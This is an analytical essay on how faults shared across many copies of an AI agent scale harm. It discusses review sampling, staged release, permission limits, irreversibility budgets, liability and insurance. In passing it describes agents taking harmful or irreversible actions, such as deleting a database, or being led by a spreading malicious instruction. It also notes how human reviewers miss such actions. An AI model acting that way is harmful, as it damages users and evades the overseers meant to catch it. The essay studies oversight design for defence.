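Harm can rise faster than the number of mistakes. A hospital that can correct one wrong prescription a day may be unable to cope with 1,000. A company that looks only at the average will miss this difference.

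The last row of the table uses a measure called expected shortfall, which banks apply to their losses. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a general version. Both work for the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. In a large group of agents, the average harm per agent in the worst cases approaches

M·p / (1 − τ) + μ

*M* is the harm per agent when the shared fault occurs, *p* is the probability that it occurs, and μ is the average harm per agent from independent faults. If τ is 0.99, the worst cases are the worst 1%. At that τ, with one harmful action per agent, a probability of 0.001 and no independent faults, the formula gives 0.1 harmful actions per agent, or 100 among 1,000 agents and 100,000 among a million. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so adding more of them does not reduce the harm per agent from a shared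 fault. Independent faults average out across agents, so they contribute only μ.

The proof assumes a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is measuring how likely such a fault is in practice.

Experiments suggest that real models fall between the two extremes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model interpret a teammate's behaviour in cooperative tasks.

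| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

The better model made about a third as many mistakes as the weaker one. But when one copy of it was wrong, all three copies were wrong about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for the weaker model. Most of the mistakes the better model avoided were therefore ones that another copy might have caught.

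Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Overlapping training data is a likely cause, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent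 Systems* (2025).

However, answering exam questions and making forecasts are different from taking harmful actions, and some questions have a wrong answer that would tempt anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers correlated failures possible among agents built on the same model but finds little evidence of them so far in deployed systems. Such a fault could be widespread, because three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

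Shared faults are more dangerous than independent ones when agents are supposed to back one another up, but less dangerous when one mistake can do all the harm. Beaumaster and Schrater point out that shared faults can help when the damage from several mistakes overlaps. For example, if any of 1,000 agents can delete the only copy of a database, independent faults would destroy it on 63% of days, but a shared fault would do so on only 0.1%.

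### What reviewing 50 runs can find

A company that cannot review 1,000 runs might review 50. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the 50 contains an independent fault is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 reviews. By contrast, a reviewer could find a shared fault that is active in every run by checking any one of them.

Whether faults are independent or shared affects how much review is worth paying for. Suppose each review costs $60, each harmful action costs $50,000, and all results stay in a test environment until the reviews are finished. Without review, the expected harm is $50,000 in both cases. If faults are independent, fifty reviews cost $3,000 but prevent only about $2,500 of expected harm. If the fault is shared, the first $60 review can prevent the entire $50,000.

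That calculation works only if the fault appears in the runs under review. If a shared fault appears only in unusual circumstances that occur in 1% of runs, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including it. A fault that appears only at the end of the financial year will not appear in a sample taken midway through the year. A company should therefore review some deliberately chosen unusual cases as well as a random sample.

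The reviewer also has to recognise the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular problem. Someone who runs the same generic check 50 times can miss the same fault every time, so two reviewers with different methods may find more faults than one reviewer who does twice as many runs.

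Very rare faults need another approach. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a chosen bad behaviour, then tracks how the highest of those probabilities grows with the number of questions. The paper uses this trend to forecast risks at up to 1,000 times as many questions as were tested. But the method requires a developer to know which behaviour to look for. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every way a flexible agent might fail, and that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most deployers can afford.

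### Comparing the policies

The next table applies several policies to the same 1,000 agents, again with a 0.1% chance of an action that does $50,000 of damage. It assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see and that a shared fault is active from the start.

| Policy | Expected harm, independent faults | Expected harm, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| No control | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Run 100 agents instead of 1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
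| Remove the permission behind half the harmful actions | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Review 50 runs before any take effect | $47,500 | $0 |
| Let 10 agents act, review them, then release the rest | $50,000 | $500 |

Running fewer agents reduces the harm in both columns, but it reduces the work completed in the same proportion, so the harm per completed task does not change.

Staged release has much the same strengths and weaknesses as sampling. It does almost nothing about independent faults but can limit a shared fault to the first ten agents. It is useful when no test environment resembles the real one closely enough, because the first agents work in real conditions. But if the fault appears only later, all 1,000 agents will already be running.

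Removing a permission works even if nobody understands the fault, because an agent that cannot delete files will not delete them. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if harm is irreversible and checks come only after the action, a deployer can lower the risk from a shared fault only by preventing the action or by reducing the share of agents exposed to the fault. Requiring approval before the action is a form of prevention, so the proof is not an argument against it.

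Isolating agents in separate groups helps against problems that spread between agents, such as a malicious instruction. If an outbreak would reach 80% of the agents, dividing them into 20 equal groups limits it to 4%, provided it starts in only one group. Isolation doesn't help with a fault in every copy's weights.

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions is now common advice. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, accepts that continuous human oversight is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule agents and how quickly reviewers respond, to catch automation bias.

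Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of rule on 2,158 recorded runs. It held the relevant action for approval in all 29 runs where an attack had influenced the agent, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing data caught 18 of them. The first rule added only nine approvals in 1,209 ordinary runs.

Deciding which actions are irreversible is harder. A reviewer working with AI help approved 148 ratings of how reversible various actions were, but only 75 matched Waghmare and Sufi's ratings. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found only moderate agreement among people who judged the risk of 125 agent actions. When people disagree about an action, treating it as irreversible is the safer default, although this adds requests for human review.

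A rule that limits each action separately can also let many small harms add up. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for each mission carried out by military AI agents. Reading a database scores 0, sending an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1, and other actions fall in between. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask for approval. Copies of an agent should share one budget. If 1,000 agents had a budget of 1 each, they could take 1,000 fully irreversible actions before anyone had to approve another.

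Most actions will fall below any such threshold, and a company still has to decide how many of them to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula. Let *s* be the cost of a review, *D* the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *a* the share of actions that go unreviewed. The average cost per action is then

s(1 − a) + D·a(1 + βa)

The factor β measures how far mistakes spread into later work. If they don't spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is to review everything if *D* exceeds *s* and nothing otherwise. If they do spread and *D* is smaller than *s*, the cheapest unreviewed share is (*s* − *D*) / 2β*D*, up to a maximum of 1. If a review costs $60 and β is 1.5, that share is about 78% for an agent that does an average of $18 of harm per unreviewed action, and about 8% for one that does $48.

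The formula assumes every review is perfect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer than 14% of dangerous commands, and at that rate a $60 review would prevent only about $7 of the $48. If reviewers are careless, the cheapest choice would be to review almost nothing. That is a reason to improve the reviews or take away permissions before giving the agent more freedom.

### Making the deployer pay

Liability can make deployers count the harm to customers and strangers, which raises *h* in the break-even condition. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly at fault.

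The European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, which means victims do not have to prove negligence, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). That study of mock jurors also considers holding companies responsible for AI agents as they are for employees, so that a company could not avoid blame by arguing that the agent acted autonomously.

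*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that liability deters nothing if the person responsible could not practicably have prevented the harm. That is true of an agent's individual mistake, but the owner chose how many agents to run and what they could access. Strict liability makes the owner pay for harm that results from that choice. A negligence rule such as Judge Hand's may not, because under it the owner is liable only for skipping a worthwhile precaution.

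Bankruptcy makes liability less effective at deterring shared faults. In the 1,000-agent example, a shared fault does $50 million of damage one day in 1,000, or $50,000 a day on average. A company worth $10 million can pay at most $10 million of that damage, so it expects to lose only $10,000 a day and has too little reason to prevent the fault. Independent faults almost never do $10 million of damage in a day, so the same company would pay for nearly all of the damage they cause.

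Insurance could pay the rest, but insurers are wary of shared faults for the same reason. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover the failure of a widely used model.

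Some insurers cover smaller losses. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists separate AI policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million. Other insurers are withdrawing. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that a standard form introduced in January 2026 lets them exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

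CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. The backstop would help victims, but it would also relieve deployers of the worst losses, which give them the strongest reason to be careful. To preserve that incentive, the government would have to charge for the protection or require safeguards in return. CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and cover could depend on their findings.

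### What caution costs

*Regulating AI Agents* acknowledges that oversight can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work alone. Many companies already accept this loss of autonomy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions. They also cite an estimate that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion in GDP over ten years. The lead author's employer, which sells AI insurance, produced the estimate by scaling an International Monetary Fund forecast by an index of how well prepared the country is. The loss is roughly a tenth of the gain in that forecast.

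The same report describes a hypothetical disaster that does about $100 billion of direct damage and reduces GDP by several trillion dollars, partly because frightened companies and insurers abandon AI. If the total loss were $3 trillion, precautions that cost $200 billion would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of such a disaster by about 7 percentage points. The loss and cost figures are both speculative, and few precautions are likely to reduce the risk that much. Cheap measures, such as reviewing the first few runs, would be worthwhile with a much smaller reduction.

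Too many checks can also make agents less safe because of approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500, and argues that the second can have the worse outcome.

Choosing a different agent can reduce how much work people need to check without increasing risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. A company that compared only accuracy would miss this reduction of about a quarter in review work.
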